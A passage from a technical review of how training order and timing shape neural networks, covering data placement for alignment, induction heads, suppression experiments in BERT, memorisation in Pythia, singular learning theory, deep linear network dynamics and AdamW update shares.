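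Differences in later training explain another part of the disagreement. Tice and colleagues' ranking changed after post-training, and Minder and colleagues found an advantage for early data in the dilemmas only when post-training matched the persona. Sam and colleagues found that early safety data protected models during fine-tuning on mathematics, while Minder and colleagues found no such protection against direct harmful requests after fine-tuning on chemistry. The content of the early data could explain this difference, since Sam and colleagues' data trained models to refuse requests throughout pretraining, while Minder and colleagues' data mostly trained them to comment on documents.

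The effect of dose is the easiest to remove, by using 0.5 billion synthetic tokens for each of Tice and colleagues' three placements and keeping the same post-training. If spreading documents throughout training still gave the lowest misalignment rate, its earlier advantage could not have come from training on eleven times as much synthetic data. Minder and colleagues' result suggests that early data might keep some advantage here, but their reflections taught the model a persona in its own voice, whereas Tice and colleagues' documents mostly described AI systems from the outside.

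## Stages of learning seen in checkpoints, and singular learning theory

A checkpoint study needs only one training run, unlike a window sweep. Researchers leave the run unchanged and test its saved checkpoints to find out when a structure or skill appears. If a network learns in stages, the best time for some interventions may be just before or during the relevant stage. Researchers can use checkpoints to identify a likely time, but they have to intervene in a training run to confirm it.

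### Induction heads

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, contain attention heads, which select other tokens in the text for each token and copy information from them. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If "Ada Lovelace" occurs early in a text, the head raises the probability of "Lovelace" after the next "Ada". The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. The first adds to each token a record of the token before it. The second finds the token whose record matches the current token, and copies it. Models with a single layer therefore don't form induction heads.

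Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They identified induction heads using repeated sequences of random tokens, where copying is the only way to predict the second half. They also measured in-context learning, the improvement in prediction as the model gets more text, by subtracting the loss on the 50th token from the loss on the 500th. In models of every size with more than one layer, induction heads formed in a short phase early in training. Most of the in-context learning appeared in the same phase, and the training loss showed a bump.

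Induction heads and the improvement in in-context learning may appear together because of a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture in ways that shifted when the heads could form. The timing of the improvement shifted too. In small models, disabling the heads after training removed much of the in-context learning ability. For large models, the evidence is mainly correlational.

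*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length in a minimal task with a simplified transformer, so this stage does not come at a fixed fraction of every run. A component's role can also change during training. In the small task of *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), first-layer heads contributed directly to predictions early on, but by the end, cutting their direct path to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 points. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports that four runs with different seeds used different heads for induction but ended with a strikingly similar overall structure.

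A checkpoint can contain a structure that the model hardly uses. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) split the internal activity of seven models into components at eight checkpoints each. They then kept only some of the components and ran the rest of the model's computation from those. Reconstructing the activity took 73% of the available components, while preserving the model's predictions took only 6.6%, with accuracy falling by 0.8 points. A study that records when a concept becomes detectable may therefore date the model's use of it too early. These figures are medians over all the checkpoints, so they don't show when the components took on their role.

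### Suppressing a structure for part of the run

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) observed a structure and then changed it. They trained BERT, a language model that fills in hidden words, and saw the loss drop steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. At the start of the drop, some attention heads began to focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Shortly afterwards, accuracy jumped on BLiMP, a test that pairs acceptable sentences with unacceptable ones.

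This order suggests that the attention structure makes the grammatical skill possible. But across 25 finished models with different seeds, the strength of the structure did not correlate with the BLiMP score. To test the connection, Chen and colleagues added a term to the ordinary loss $L_{\text{MLM}}$:

$$L(x)=L_{\text{MLM}}(x)+\lambda\sum_i\sum_{x_j\in D(x_i)}\gamma(x_i,x_j).$$

Here $D(x_i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on the word $x_i$, and $\gamma$ is the strongest attention between $x_i$ and a given word in that set. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses the structure and a negative one promotes it. In some runs, $\lambda$ started positive and was later set to zero.

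| Syntactic attention | Loss at 100,000 steps | BLiMP | Loss at 300,000 steps | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |

Permanent suppression damaged grammar, so the model's grammar depends on this structure or something closely tied to it. Brief suppression slightly lowered the loss at 100,000 steps, but this gain was gone by 300,000. Chen and colleagues chose 3,000 steps of suppression because it gave the lowest loss at 100,000, which biases the comparison at that point in its favor.

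The worst time to end the suppression was around step 6,000. With syntactic attention suppressed, the loss showed a separate early drop at about that point, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a competing strategy based on more distant words. Models whose suppression ended during this drop did worse on every measure than those whose suppression ended before or after it. When suppression lasted longer, the usual surge in syntactic attention never occurred, but the damage to overall quality was limited.

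Dose alone can't explain this pattern, because longer suppression would then do more harm. Recovery time doesn't explain it either, since the pattern was much the same when Chen and colleagues tested every model 50,000 steps after suppression ended. However, the learning rate was warming up until step 10,000, so ending suppression at different steps before then also meant ending it at different learning rates.

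The paper's main text describes the competing transition as the end of a critical period. An appendix rejects the term on the grounds that models learn the suppressed behaviour as soon as they can, but this is true only for the brief suppressions. Every suppression began at step 0, so the experiment cannot show whether the same suppression would do less harm if it started later.

### When a model remembers what it read

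Checkpoints can also show how long the effect of a particular text lasts. A low loss on a training text is weak evidence of memorisation, because the text may simply be easy to predict. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, corrected for this with difference-in-differences, a method from economics. Let $\bar Y_c(g)$ be the average log-probability that checkpoint $c$ gives to texts from training step $g$, and $\bar Y_c(\infty)$ the same for texts outside the training set. The estimated memorisation is

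$$\tau_{g,c}=\big(\bar Y_c(g)-\bar Y_{g-1}(g)\big)-\big(\bar Y_c(\infty)-\bar Y_{g-1}(\infty)\big).$$

The first bracket is the model's improvement on the trained texts since just before it saw them. The second is its improvement on unseen texts over the same period, which estimates how much it would have improved on the trained texts without training on them. This estimate assumes that the model would otherwise have improved equally on both groups.

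Lesci and colleagues applied it to the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion weights, using checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. Larger models memorised more, and for longer. Immediately after training on a text, memorisation was stronger for texts from early in the run than for later ones. But by the end of the first pass through the data, much of this early memorisation was no longer detectable, and the models remembered the most recent texts best. Lesci and colleagues suggest that the learning rate explains both patterns, because large early updates store new information strongly and overwrite older information. They advise using the early part of the run for text that a model should learn from but not memorise.

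This agrees with the re-evaluation curves of Bergsma and colleagues, except that those curves rose again just before the end of training. The measurements on Pythia would not show such a rise, because the first pass ended at step 95,000 of 143,000, when the learning rate on a cosine schedule is still at least a quarter of its peak.

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) changed the training documents of OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. They looked for facts, such as the capital of France, that a model first answered correctly at a given early checkpoint. They then returned to the previous checkpoint, replaced the documents that mentioned, in this example, both "Paris" and "France", and repeated the 150 or 500 steps in between.

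The retrained models answered fewer of these questions correctly, but still scored 31 to 67 points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either term prevented the learning completely. This meant replacing 17% to 44% of the documents, compared with 0.5% to 4.7% for the narrower change. Moving relevant documents from the next stretch of training to an earlier point made the model learn some facts sooner. Accuracy on facts that weren't targeted barely changed in any of these tests.

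Some school-science questions have no pair of names to search for, so Nadkarni and colleagues used a keyword search engine to find relevant documents. Replacing those documents lowered the smaller model's accuracy on newly learned questions from 90% to 48%.

The experiment shows that recent documents help cause a fact to appear at a particular checkpoint. It doesn't show the best time to teach the fact, since Nadkarni and colleagues tested each model right after the changed stretch. A model might have learned a missing fact from later documents, or forgotten one it learned early.

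### Why one influence score is not enough

Retraining for every document would be far too expensive, so researchers estimate the effects instead. This is data attribution. The classic tool, the influence function, estimates how a small increase in the weight of example $i$ would change some quantity $\phi$, such as the loss on another example:

$$\mathrm{IF}(i,\phi)=-\nabla\phi(w^*)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i(w^*),$$

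where $\ell_i$ is the loss on the example and $H$ is the Hessian of the total loss at the final weights $w^*$. The formula assumes that training has converged to a single minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction there. As Lesci and colleagues point out, language models typically satisfy none of these conditions. The formula also contains no information about when the network saw the example.

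Other methods add up an example's estimated effects over many checkpoints. Even a correct total can hide when those effects occur. If an example helps with a skill early in training and hinders it later, the two effects can cancel and leave a score near zero. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, therefore propose tracking influence throughout training. They use singular learning theory to explain why they expect influence to change.

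### Singular learning theory

In a neural network, many settings of the weights compute the same function. For example, suppose a network with weights $a$ and $b$ outputs $abx$ for the input $x$. If the correct output is $x$, every pair with $ab=1$ is a perfect solution, so the solutions form a curve instead of a point. Statisticians call such models singular. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes how learning works in them.

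Its central quantity is the learning coefficient $\lambda$, which measures how much room there is around a solution. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, define it through the volume $V(\varepsilon)$ of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum:

$$\lambda=-\lim_{\varepsilon\to0}\log_2\frac{V(\varepsilon/2)}{V(\varepsilon)}.$$

If two weights each have one correct value and the loss is $a^2+b^2$, the low-loss region is a disc with area proportional to $\varepsilon$. Halving $\varepsilon$ halves the area, so $\lambda=1$. In the network with $ab=1$, the region is a thin strip along the curve, with width proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so $\lambda=\tfrac12$. A solution with more freedom, or degeneracy, has a lower coefficient and counts as simpler in the theory, because specifying it takes less precision.

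The theory concerns Bayesian learning, which keeps a probability distribution over all possible weights. After $n$ examples, this distribution, the posterior, is proportional to $e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)$, where $L_n$ is the average loss and $\varphi$ is the distribution before any data. If $U$ and $V$ are the regions around two competing solutions $u$ and $v$, then for large $n$

$$\log\frac{p(U)}{p(V)}\approx n\,[L_n(v)-L_n(u)]+[\lambda(v)-\lambda(u)]\log n.$$

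Suppose that $v$ has a loss 0.01 lower than $u$ but a learning coefficient 5 higher. The advantage of $v$ grows as $0.01n$ and that of $u$ as $5\log n$. The simpler solution $u$ dominates until about 4,200 examples, after which the more accurate $v$ does. In singular learning theory, this switch is a phase transition, and a network that goes through several of them learns in stages.

### Influence at a transition

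Lee and colleagues give each example $k$ an adjustable weight $\beta_k$ in the posterior, which becomes proportional to $\varphi(w)\exp(-\sum_k\beta_k\ell_k(w))$. Differentiating the average loss on example $j$ with respect to the weight of example $i$ gives the Bayesian influence function:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\beta_i}\mathbb{E}[\ell_j]=-\operatorname{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j).$$

If weight settings that are good for $i$ also tend to be good for $j$, the covariance is positive and emphasizing $i$ more lowers the loss on $j$. The formula does not use an inverse Hessian, so it also applies at checkpoints in the middle of training.

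During a transition, a share $\pi$ of the posterior is at the new solution and $1-\pi$ at the old one. The covariance then splits into three parts:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j)=(1-\pi)\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{old}}+\pi\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{new}}+\pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta_i\Delta_j,$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the change in the average loss on example $i$ from the old solution to the new one. The last part exists because extra weight on $i$ tips the balance towards whichever solution suits $i$ better, and this also affects $j$. It is largest when $\pi=\tfrac12$, about 25 times as large as when $\pi=0.99$. Influence can therefore peak during a transition. It can also change sign, for instance if the new solution is better for $i$ but worse for $j$.

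Lee and colleagues first tested this on a two-layer linear network, a type known to learn in stages. It learned the features of eight living things, first telling animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally one mammal from another. Training on the dog lowered the loss on the sparrow while the network was separating animals from plants, but raised it when the network began to separate mammals from birds. Formulas for this network gave a similar pattern, as did retraining without the dog. The agreement with retraining is partly due to selection, because Lee and colleagues display the sampling settings that matched it best.

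They also removed the dog for only 100 epochs at a time, at different points in a 10,000-epoch run. This changed the loss for the cat and the sparrow most near the peaks in influence, and the sparrow's peak came earlier. But they measured the loss during the removal, so the result covers only immediate effects, not those that remain at the end of training.

In a Pythia model with 14 million weights, the measured influence between tokens in repeated patterns grew from around step 128 until about step 30,000 and then fell. At first, opening brackets helped the model predict closing brackets and vice versa, but later they interfered with each other. The public checkpoints were too far apart to show clearly how induction heads formed, so Lee and colleagues trained another copy and saved it every 100 steps. Influence between repeated tokens rose sharply as the heads formed, but the standard induction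 score, a simpler measure, began to rise slightly earlier.

In their most direct test of timing, they counted a 3-million-weight model's errors on repeated patterns four times as heavily for 500 steps, starting at a different step in each run. Without this change, induction heads formed at about step 7,000.

| Window with extra weight | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|
| Before step 2,000 | Delayed or disrupted |
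| Steps 2,000–2,500 | Little change in when they formed |
| Steps 4,000–4,500 and 5,000–5,500 | Formed sooner, as early as step 5,000 |

Intervening in the early windows did harm, when influence was unfavourable, and intervening in the later ones helped, when influence was quickly becoming favourable. All runs shared the same initial weights and data order, which makes the comparison cleaner but means the result comes from a single seed. The experiment measured the induction score, so it is unknown whether the faster models ended with a lower loss. A peak in influence is a reason to try intervening at that point, though this experiment supports doing so only for speeding up one circuit.

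Early emphasis is not always harmful. When Wang and Murfet gave similar tokens four times the usual weight throughout training, also in a model with 3 million parameters, induction heads formed sooner and often in greater numbers. Part of the disruption in the short early windows may therefore have come from removing the extra weight, much as the timing of release mattered in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

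### From posteriors to gradient descent

Singular learning theory describes a posterior, whereas gradient descent follows one path through the weights. Wang and Murfet call the link between the two a hypothesis, and their experiments give it some support. They trained small transformers to judge strings of parentheses, using data that fit two rules equally well: counting the parentheses or checking that they nest properly. They then added strings chosen to raise the learning coefficient of the nesting solution, and all 100 retrained models adopted the counting rule, as the theory predicts. A second set, meant to make counting more complex, did shift models towards nesting, but it did so by lowering the nesting solution's coefficient instead. Both sets were in the data from the start of training, so the experiments test the theory's account of which solution models learn, but not its account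 of when they learn it.

The linear network gives the theory less support than it seems to. Lee and colleagues derive their formulas for it from the equations of gradient descent, and these formulas produce the peaks and sign changes without using a posterior. In the larger models, the sampling method stays close to one checkpoint's weights, so it may never reach a competing solution some distance away. If it doesn't, the mixture of two solutions would not explain the measured peaks.

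Singular learning theory cannot explain a lasting effect of the order of training examples unless something stops gradient descent from reaching the Bayesian posterior. The posterior depends on which examples the learner has seen but not on their order, so blurred images followed by sharp ones give the same posterior as the reverse.

One proposal is that gradient descent behaves like a random search that moves less freely as training goes on. A network that has seen only blurred images by the time the search slows down would stay near a solution suited to blur. Noisier updates should then lengthen the critical period. Smaller batches did lengthen it in an informal test with blurred CIFAR-10 images, but the estimated learning coefficient gave little indication of when the period ended. The recovery Pawlak reported after a reset of the learning rate also fits the proposal, although larger steps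 could explain it without reference to posteriors. The smooth decline in accuracy as the blur lasts longer is harder to reconcile with the proposal, since a choice between two solutions should produce a sudden drop.

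## What deep linear networks explain about early learning

Singular learning theory does not describe gradient descent directly. For deep linear networks, researchers can solve the equations of gradient descent exactly. Such a network has several layers of weights but no nonlinear units between them, so it only multiplies its input by one matrix after another:

$$\hat y=W_D\cdots W_2W_1x.$$

The product of these matrices is a single matrix, so a one-layer network could compute the same output. The extra layers still change how the network learns, because the error depends on products of weights and is no longer convex. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solves the equations describing this learning for a special set of starting weights.

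### How one feature grows

The solution splits the task into features. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the matrix of correlations between inputs and correct outputs contains everything the network can learn. Its singular value decomposition is a sum of terms $s_\alpha u_\alpha v_\alpha^{\top}$. Each term links a pattern in the input, $v_\alpha$, to a pattern in the output, $u_\alpha$, and the singular value $s_\alpha$ gives the strength of the link. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) uses the example of a network that learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The distinction between animals and plants is a stronger feature than the one between birds and fish.

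If the starting weights line up with these patterns, the features do not interfere with one another and each follows its own equation. Let $s$ be the strength of a feature and $a$ the amount the network has learned so far. Then

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=s-a\ \text{(one layer)},\qquad \tau\frac{da}{dt}=2a(s-a)\ \text{(two layers)}.$$

The time constant $\tau$ is inversely proportional to the learning rate. The term $s-a$ is the remaining error, so learning slows as $a$ approaches $s$. The factor $2a$ appears because $a$ is now the product of two weights, and the gradient for each weight is multiplied by the other. A feature that starts near zero therefore grows slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off.

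Starting from $a_0$, a two-layer network half-learns a feature after

$$t_{1/2}=\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\frac{s-a_0}{a_0}.$$

The table compares a strong and a weak feature that both start at 0.001, with times in units of $\tau$.

| Strength of feature | Half-learned, one layer | Half-learned, two layers | Share learned at time 2, one layer | Share learned at time 2, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.69 | 1.33 | 86% | 98% |
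| 1 | 0.69 | 3.45 | 86% | 5% |

A one-layer network learns both features at the same pace, but at time 2 a two-layer network has almost finished learning the strong feature and has barely begun learning the weak one. A change in the data at that moment would therefore affect the two features very differently.

More layers slow the start further. With $D$ layers of weights, the equation becomes

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=D\,a^{2-2/D}(s-a).$$

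At $a=0.001$, the factor in front of $s-a$ is 1 for one layer, 0.002 for two and 0.0003 for three. In a network with two or more layers, a feature that starts at exactly zero is never learned, because this factor stays at zero.

The equation has no term for the network's age. A feature with strength 0.001 grows as fast late in training as it would have at the start, so the model has no built-in loss of plasticity, and any critical period in it must have another cause.

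### Competition between two pathways

If the training data fully determine the solution, early training does no lasting damage in this model. Every feature that starts above zero eventually reaches full strength, and every local minimum of the loss is a global minimum. Early training can have a lasting effect only if several solutions fit the training data equally well.

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, studied two settings of this kind. In the first, the network has two pathways, A and B, comparable to two eyes. Both receive the same input, and the network adds their outputs. If $a$ and $b$ are the amounts of a feature that each pathway has learned, then for pathways with two layers

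$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=2a(s-a-b),\qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt}=2b(s-a-b).$$

Learning stops once $a+b=s$, however the two pathways divide the feature. While both are learning, they grow by the same percentage, so the ratio $a/b$ stays constant. Suppose both start at 0.001, the feature has strength $s=3$, and an experimenter freezes B for the first half of a time constant. Pathway A grows about twentyfold during the freeze. It keeps that twentyfold lead when B resumes learning, and ends up with about 95% of the feature. The same freeze has no effect after the network has learned the feature, because no error remains to drive learning in either pathway.

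The same lead gives a pathway a larger share of the feature when the pathways are deeper. If A leads by 0.002 to 0.001, it ends up with 67% of the feature when the pathways have two layers and 98% when they have three.

Kleinman and colleagues confirmed this pattern by training a network with four layers in each pathway. They froze pathway B for 150 epochs, beginning at epoch 0, 400 or 750. After the early freeze, pathway A learned all the features. The middle freeze affected only the weaker features, which the network had not yet learned, and the late freeze had almost no effect. Because this window sweep used equal doses and a constant learning rate, neither of the usual confounds can explain the result. However, the network's combined output was the same in every case. The timing determined which pathway held each feature, so it would affect performance only if one pathway later had to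 work alone.

The model also reproduces the result of a classic animal experiment. In 1972 Guillery deprived one eye of sight and damaged a small area of the other. The deprived eye later learned only the visual information that the damaged area could no longer supply. Similarly, when Kleinman and colleagues froze B at the start and permanently removed one feature from A, B learned only that feature.

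Repeating the window sweep with two common nonlinear units, tanh and ReLU, gave much the same pattern, except that with ReLU the middle freeze also slightly affected features the network had partly learned. The result therefore does not depend on exact linearity, but these networks were small and learned the same simple task, so it may not hold for large image or language models.

### When the first task harms accuracy

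The second setting does show lasting harm to accuracy. The network trains on only some of the entries in a 100-by-100 table of numbers and has to fill in the rest. The table has low rank, meaning a few features generate all its entries. A deep linear network that starts with small weights tends to find a low-rank solution, because it learns features one at a time and stops when they fit the known entries.

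Kleinman and colleagues trained networks to fill in the unknown entries of a rank-10 table, then trained them for 30,000 epochs on a rank-5 table. Each table had 2,000 known entries. If the switch came within about 10,000 epochs, before the networks had learned many features of the first table, they still found a low-rank solution for the second. If it came later, they kept some of the old features, and although they could still fit the known entries of the second table, they filled in the unknown ones less accurately.

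The damage depended on the rank of the first table and the amount of new data. A first table of rank 2 or 5 did no harm, because it left no surplus features. With 3,000 or 4,000 known entries, the network recovered even from the rank-10 table, because that much new data ruled out the old features.

Another version resembled Ash and Adams's warm-start experiments. The network was trained first on 1,000 entries of a table and then on all 1,500 available entries. A long first phase again increased the error, and the increase was larger in deeper networks. One-layer networks were unaffected by either kind of poor start, but only because they learn each entry separately and cannot fill in missing ones. In the experiment with two tables, the error after a fresh start was 0.795 with one layer, 0.053 with two and 0.0001 with three. Deeper networks may therefore appear more sensitive partly because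 their increases in error are measured against a much lower baseline.

The learning rate was constant here too, which shows that a critical period does not require learning-rate decay. But the experiment varied only the length of the first phase, so networks with a longer first phase also trained more on the wrong table. Kleinman and colleagues did not test whether the same number of epochs on that table would do less harm later in training. They conclude that depth and the structure of the data matter more than details of the optimiser. That holds for these small networks, but the learning rate could still play a large role in image classifiers.

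### Forgetting from one phase to the next

The same mathematics can describe pretraining followed by fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues used a two-layer linear network to explain why longer pretraining can make a model more fragile. Suppose that someone adds random noise with standard deviation $\gamma$ to every weight of a finished network with $d$-by-$d$ weight matrices. Learning a feature of strength $\sigma$ during pretraining reduces the loss by $\sigma^2$, but it also gives the noise larger weights to act on, which raises the loss by $2d\gamma^2\sigma$. The feature is worth learning only if

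$$\sigma>2d\gamma^2.$$

Pretraining learns the strongest features first, so after some point every new feature does more harm than good. With more noise, this point comes earlier, as it did in the experiments. The calculation does not include learning-rate decay, so decay is not necessary for this kind of fragility, though it may still increase fragility in real models.

Feng and colleagues extended this network to three phases to explain why early exposure protects what a model learns in post-training. Their theory assumes that all three tasks link the same input patterns to the same output patterns and differ only in the strengths of the links. It divides the features into three kinds:

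| Kind of feature | Strength in pretraining | Strength in post-training | Strength in later fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | The same in all phases | The same | The same |
| Inconsistent | Lower | Higher | Lower |
| Specialised | Its inputs never occur | $\beta$ | Its inputs never occur |

The theory has three theorems:

1. A network that sees some target data during pretraining learns the specialised features, and one that does not see any cannot learn them.
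2. In post-training, the exposed network uses the specialised features to fit the target data. The other network can only adjust the inconsistent ones.
3. Later fine-tuning raises the loss on the target data more in the unexposed network than in the exposed one.

The third theorem follows from the gradient containing the covariance of the inputs. Fine-tuning data never activate the inputs of a specialised feature, so the gradient in that direction is zero and the feature does not change. An inconsistent feature moves from its post-training strength $\sigma_{\text{post}}$ to its fine-tuning strength $\sigma_{\text{ft}}$, which adds $(\sigma_{\text{post}}-\sigma_{\text{ft}})^2$ to the loss on the target data.

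### How much early data the theory requires

If target data make up a share $\alpha$ of pretraining, a specialised feature of strength $\beta$ initially grows as fast as an ordinary feature of strength $\alpha\beta$. With $\beta=20$ and a 5% share, $\alpha\beta=1$. A small share can therefore be enough to learn the feature if it is strong.

In the formal version, pretraining stops when the network has room for only one of the two weaker kinds of feature. The specialised features must then come before the inconsistent ones:

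$$\alpha\beta>(1-\alpha)\,\sigma_{\text{pre}}+\alpha\,\sigma_{\text{post}}.$$

In the 135-million-weight language models of Feng and colleagues, one full pass through the target data made up about 3% of pretraining, so $\beta$ would have to be at least 30 times $\sigma_{\text{pre}}$. The requirement is less strict if pretraining continues for longer, since the exposed network then learns both kinds of features. But fine-tuning would then overwrite the inconsistent features in both networks and raise both losses by the same amount, so the exposed network would not forget less. It would still end with a lower loss, because only it has the specialised features.

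The published conditions also conflict with one another. They require the strength of an inconsistent feature to rise by more than $2\beta$ between pretraining and post-training. This makes the inconsistent feature stronger than the specialised feature in the target data, so no mixture could put the specialised feature first. The last proof uses the limit on $\beta$ to establish a bound, but the bound also holds without the limit if post-training converges closely enough, so dropping the limit can repair the argument.

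A more serious weakness is that the second theorem sets unlearned features to exactly zero before post-training, whereas real starting weights are small but not zero. Because post-training uses only target data, a specialised feature with $\beta=20$ that starts at 0.001 is half-learned in about a quarter of a time constant. Pretraining with a 5% share of target data would take twenty times as long. So if a feature is strong enough to emerge from a small share of pretraining data, post-training could soon learn it without any early exposure.

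The repaired theory also predicts that the exposed network has a lower loss right after post-training, because the unexposed network lacks the stronger feature. But in the language models, early exposure did not noticeably lower this loss. The results better fit another prediction, that the exposed network retains more of its general pretraining because it does not have to alter shared features during post-training. Feng and colleagues observed this better retention in all four combinations of data at 135 million weights. At 1 billion weights, exposure to instruction data improved retention of general text even though it did not noticeably improve retention of the instruction data.

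### Testing the assumptions

The exact solution needs starting weights that are small, balanced between layers and aligned with the features. Saxe and colleagues also simulated linear networks with small random weights and a network with tanh units, and the solution approximated both reasonably well. They warn that the match with nonlinear networks probably depends on the problem. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) raises a stronger objection, that there is no reason to expect balance in standard networks with practical starting weights. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) describes a case in which balanced, separate features do not emerge in sequence, so balance does not always guarantee sequential learning either.

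Larger starting weights make the network learn strong and weak features closer together in time. If both features in the earlier example start at 0.1 instead of 0.001, the two-layer network half-learns them at 0.56 and 1.10 time constants. The gap shrinks from 2.1 time constants to 0.5, so there is much less time in which a change in the data would affect only the weaker feature.

The assumption that different tasks share singular vectors is harder to check in language models. Saxe and colleagues tested a related condition on handwritten digits. Pretraining a linear network to reproduce its input should help it classify digits later if the main patterns in the images match the input patterns that the classification task uses. The patterns approximately matched, and pretraining did speed up learning. The theory of early exposure would need a similar match between web text, music and chemistry,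 but nobody has shown one. For the table-filling task, Kleinman and colleagues avoided the assumption by deriving equations for how the patterns change after a switch, and these equations agreed with simulated training.

Exact solutions also leave out the noise from small random batches. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) added this noise to the equations. It slowed learning, but the networks still learned the strongest features first, even when the weights were not exactly balanced or aligned. Assuming that every step uses the full dataset therefore has fairly little effect on the predicted order of learning.

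Changing the optimiser has a larger effect. Muon, which the developers of DeepSeek-V4 used, makes each update to a weight matrix about equally large in every direction the update changes. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analysed a simplified version in a two-layer linear network. The network learned all features at the same speed, so it finished learning the weaker ones first, and there was no period in which it had the strong features but not the weak ones.

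They also trained a small nonlinear classifier on images of handwritten digits, each with an added bright pixel whose position indicated the correct digit. With ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the network relied only on the digit's shape for much longer than with Muon. Conclusions drawn with one optimiser about which features a network learns early may therefore not hold for another.

### Which experiments fit

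The linear model explains well why a poor start can do lasting harm to image classifiers, and why the harm is greater in deeper networks. It also explains why the harm can persist even though the network can still learn: the old solution already fits the new training data.

The two-pathway model does not explain when blur does the most damage. Achille and colleagues found that the damage peaked around epoch 30. In the model, the advantage pathway A gains from a freeze depends on the total remaining error during the freeze. This error only falls, so the earliest window always has the largest effect. Blur also changes the inputs instead of freezing weights, so a model of it would have to include the false patterns the network learns from blurred images.

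The model also doesn't explain the recovery that Pawlak saw in blurred networks after a learning-rate reset. In these equations, the learning rate affects only the speed of training, through $\tau$, and not the path. This partly justifies measuring dose by the summed learning rate, at least for plain gradient descent with small steps. But it means that a network that has settled on a poor solution would stay there at any learning rate. Recovery must depend on something the equations omit, such as large steps or noise.

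The deep linear model is of little help in deciding where to place special data in a single pass of language-model training, because its results mostly describe networks that have finished learning each task. In the placement experiments, the special data often came while the language model was still improving and the learning rate was falling, so the final loss depended on how much of each update remained at the end of training.

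## Learning rate, noise and how much each step leaves in the final weights

The effect of special data added during a language model's training depends on how much of each update remains in the final weights. For AdamW, a short calculation gives this amount for every step.

### AdamW's weights as a moving average

At every step, AdamW shrinks each weight slightly and then subtracts a rescaled gradient $u_t$:

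$$w_t=(1-\eta_t\lambda)\,w_{t-1}-\eta_t u_t,$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight decay. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset*, pointed out that this is an exponential moving average. With $\alpha_t=\eta_t\lambda$ and $x_t=-u_t/\lambda$, the same step reads

$$w_t=(1-\alpha_t)\,w_{t-1}+\alpha_t x_t.$$

Each step thus replaces a small fraction $\alpha_t$ of the old weight with something new. If the fraction were always 10%, the latest update would make up 10% of the current weight, the one before it 9%, and the one before that 8.1%. In *Straight to Zero*, Bergsma and colleagues extended the calculation to a changing learning rate. After $T$ steps, update $i$ has the share

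$$c_i=\eta_i\lambda\prod_{j=i+1}^{T}(1-\eta_j\lambda).$$

Each update's share of the final weights starts at $\eta_i\lambda$, and every later step shrinks it. The shares of all the updates and of the initial weights add up to 1.

Dividing the shares of two neighbouring steps shows when it is better to come later:

$$\frac{c_{i+1}}{c_i}=\frac{\eta_{i+1}}{\eta_i\,(1-\eta_{i+1}\lambda)}.$$

At a constant learning rate this ratio is above 1, so each update leaves more in the final weights than the one before. If the rate falls by more than the fraction $\eta_{i+1}\lambda$ in one step, the later update leaves less. The two effects cancel when $\alpha_i=1/i$, and the final weights are then a plain average of all the updates. Luo and colleagues' small model of curricula uses the same rule during its decay.

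At a constant rate, an update's share falls to about 37% of its initial size after $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. Dividing by the length of the run gives the timescale

$$\tau=\frac{1}{\eta\lambda T},$$

with $\eta$ as the peak rate. Wang and Aitchison's experiments suggest that this is a useful quantity to tune. They trained two image classifiers on parts of ImageNet with 80 to about 1,280 images per class, and a 124-million-weight GPT on a quarter, half and all of a text corpus. The best weight decay fell steeply as the dataset grew, but the best timescale, measured in passes through the data, hardly changed. Single-pass language-model training is somewhat different. Bergsma and colleagues cite *Power Lines* (2025) for the finding that the best $\tau$ shrinks as tokens per weight increase, so a longer run should forget a larger fraction of its data.

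### A run with a timescale of 0.2

Suppose that $\tau=0.2$ and there is no warm-up. If $\hat t$ is the fraction of the run completed, the share per unit of training is

$$c(\hat t)=5\,e^{-5(1-\hat t)}\ \text{(constant rate)},\qquad c(\hat t)=5(1-\hat t)\,e^{-2.5(1-\hat t)^2}\ \text{(linear decay to zero)}.$$

The table adds these up over parts of the run, leaving out the initial weights.

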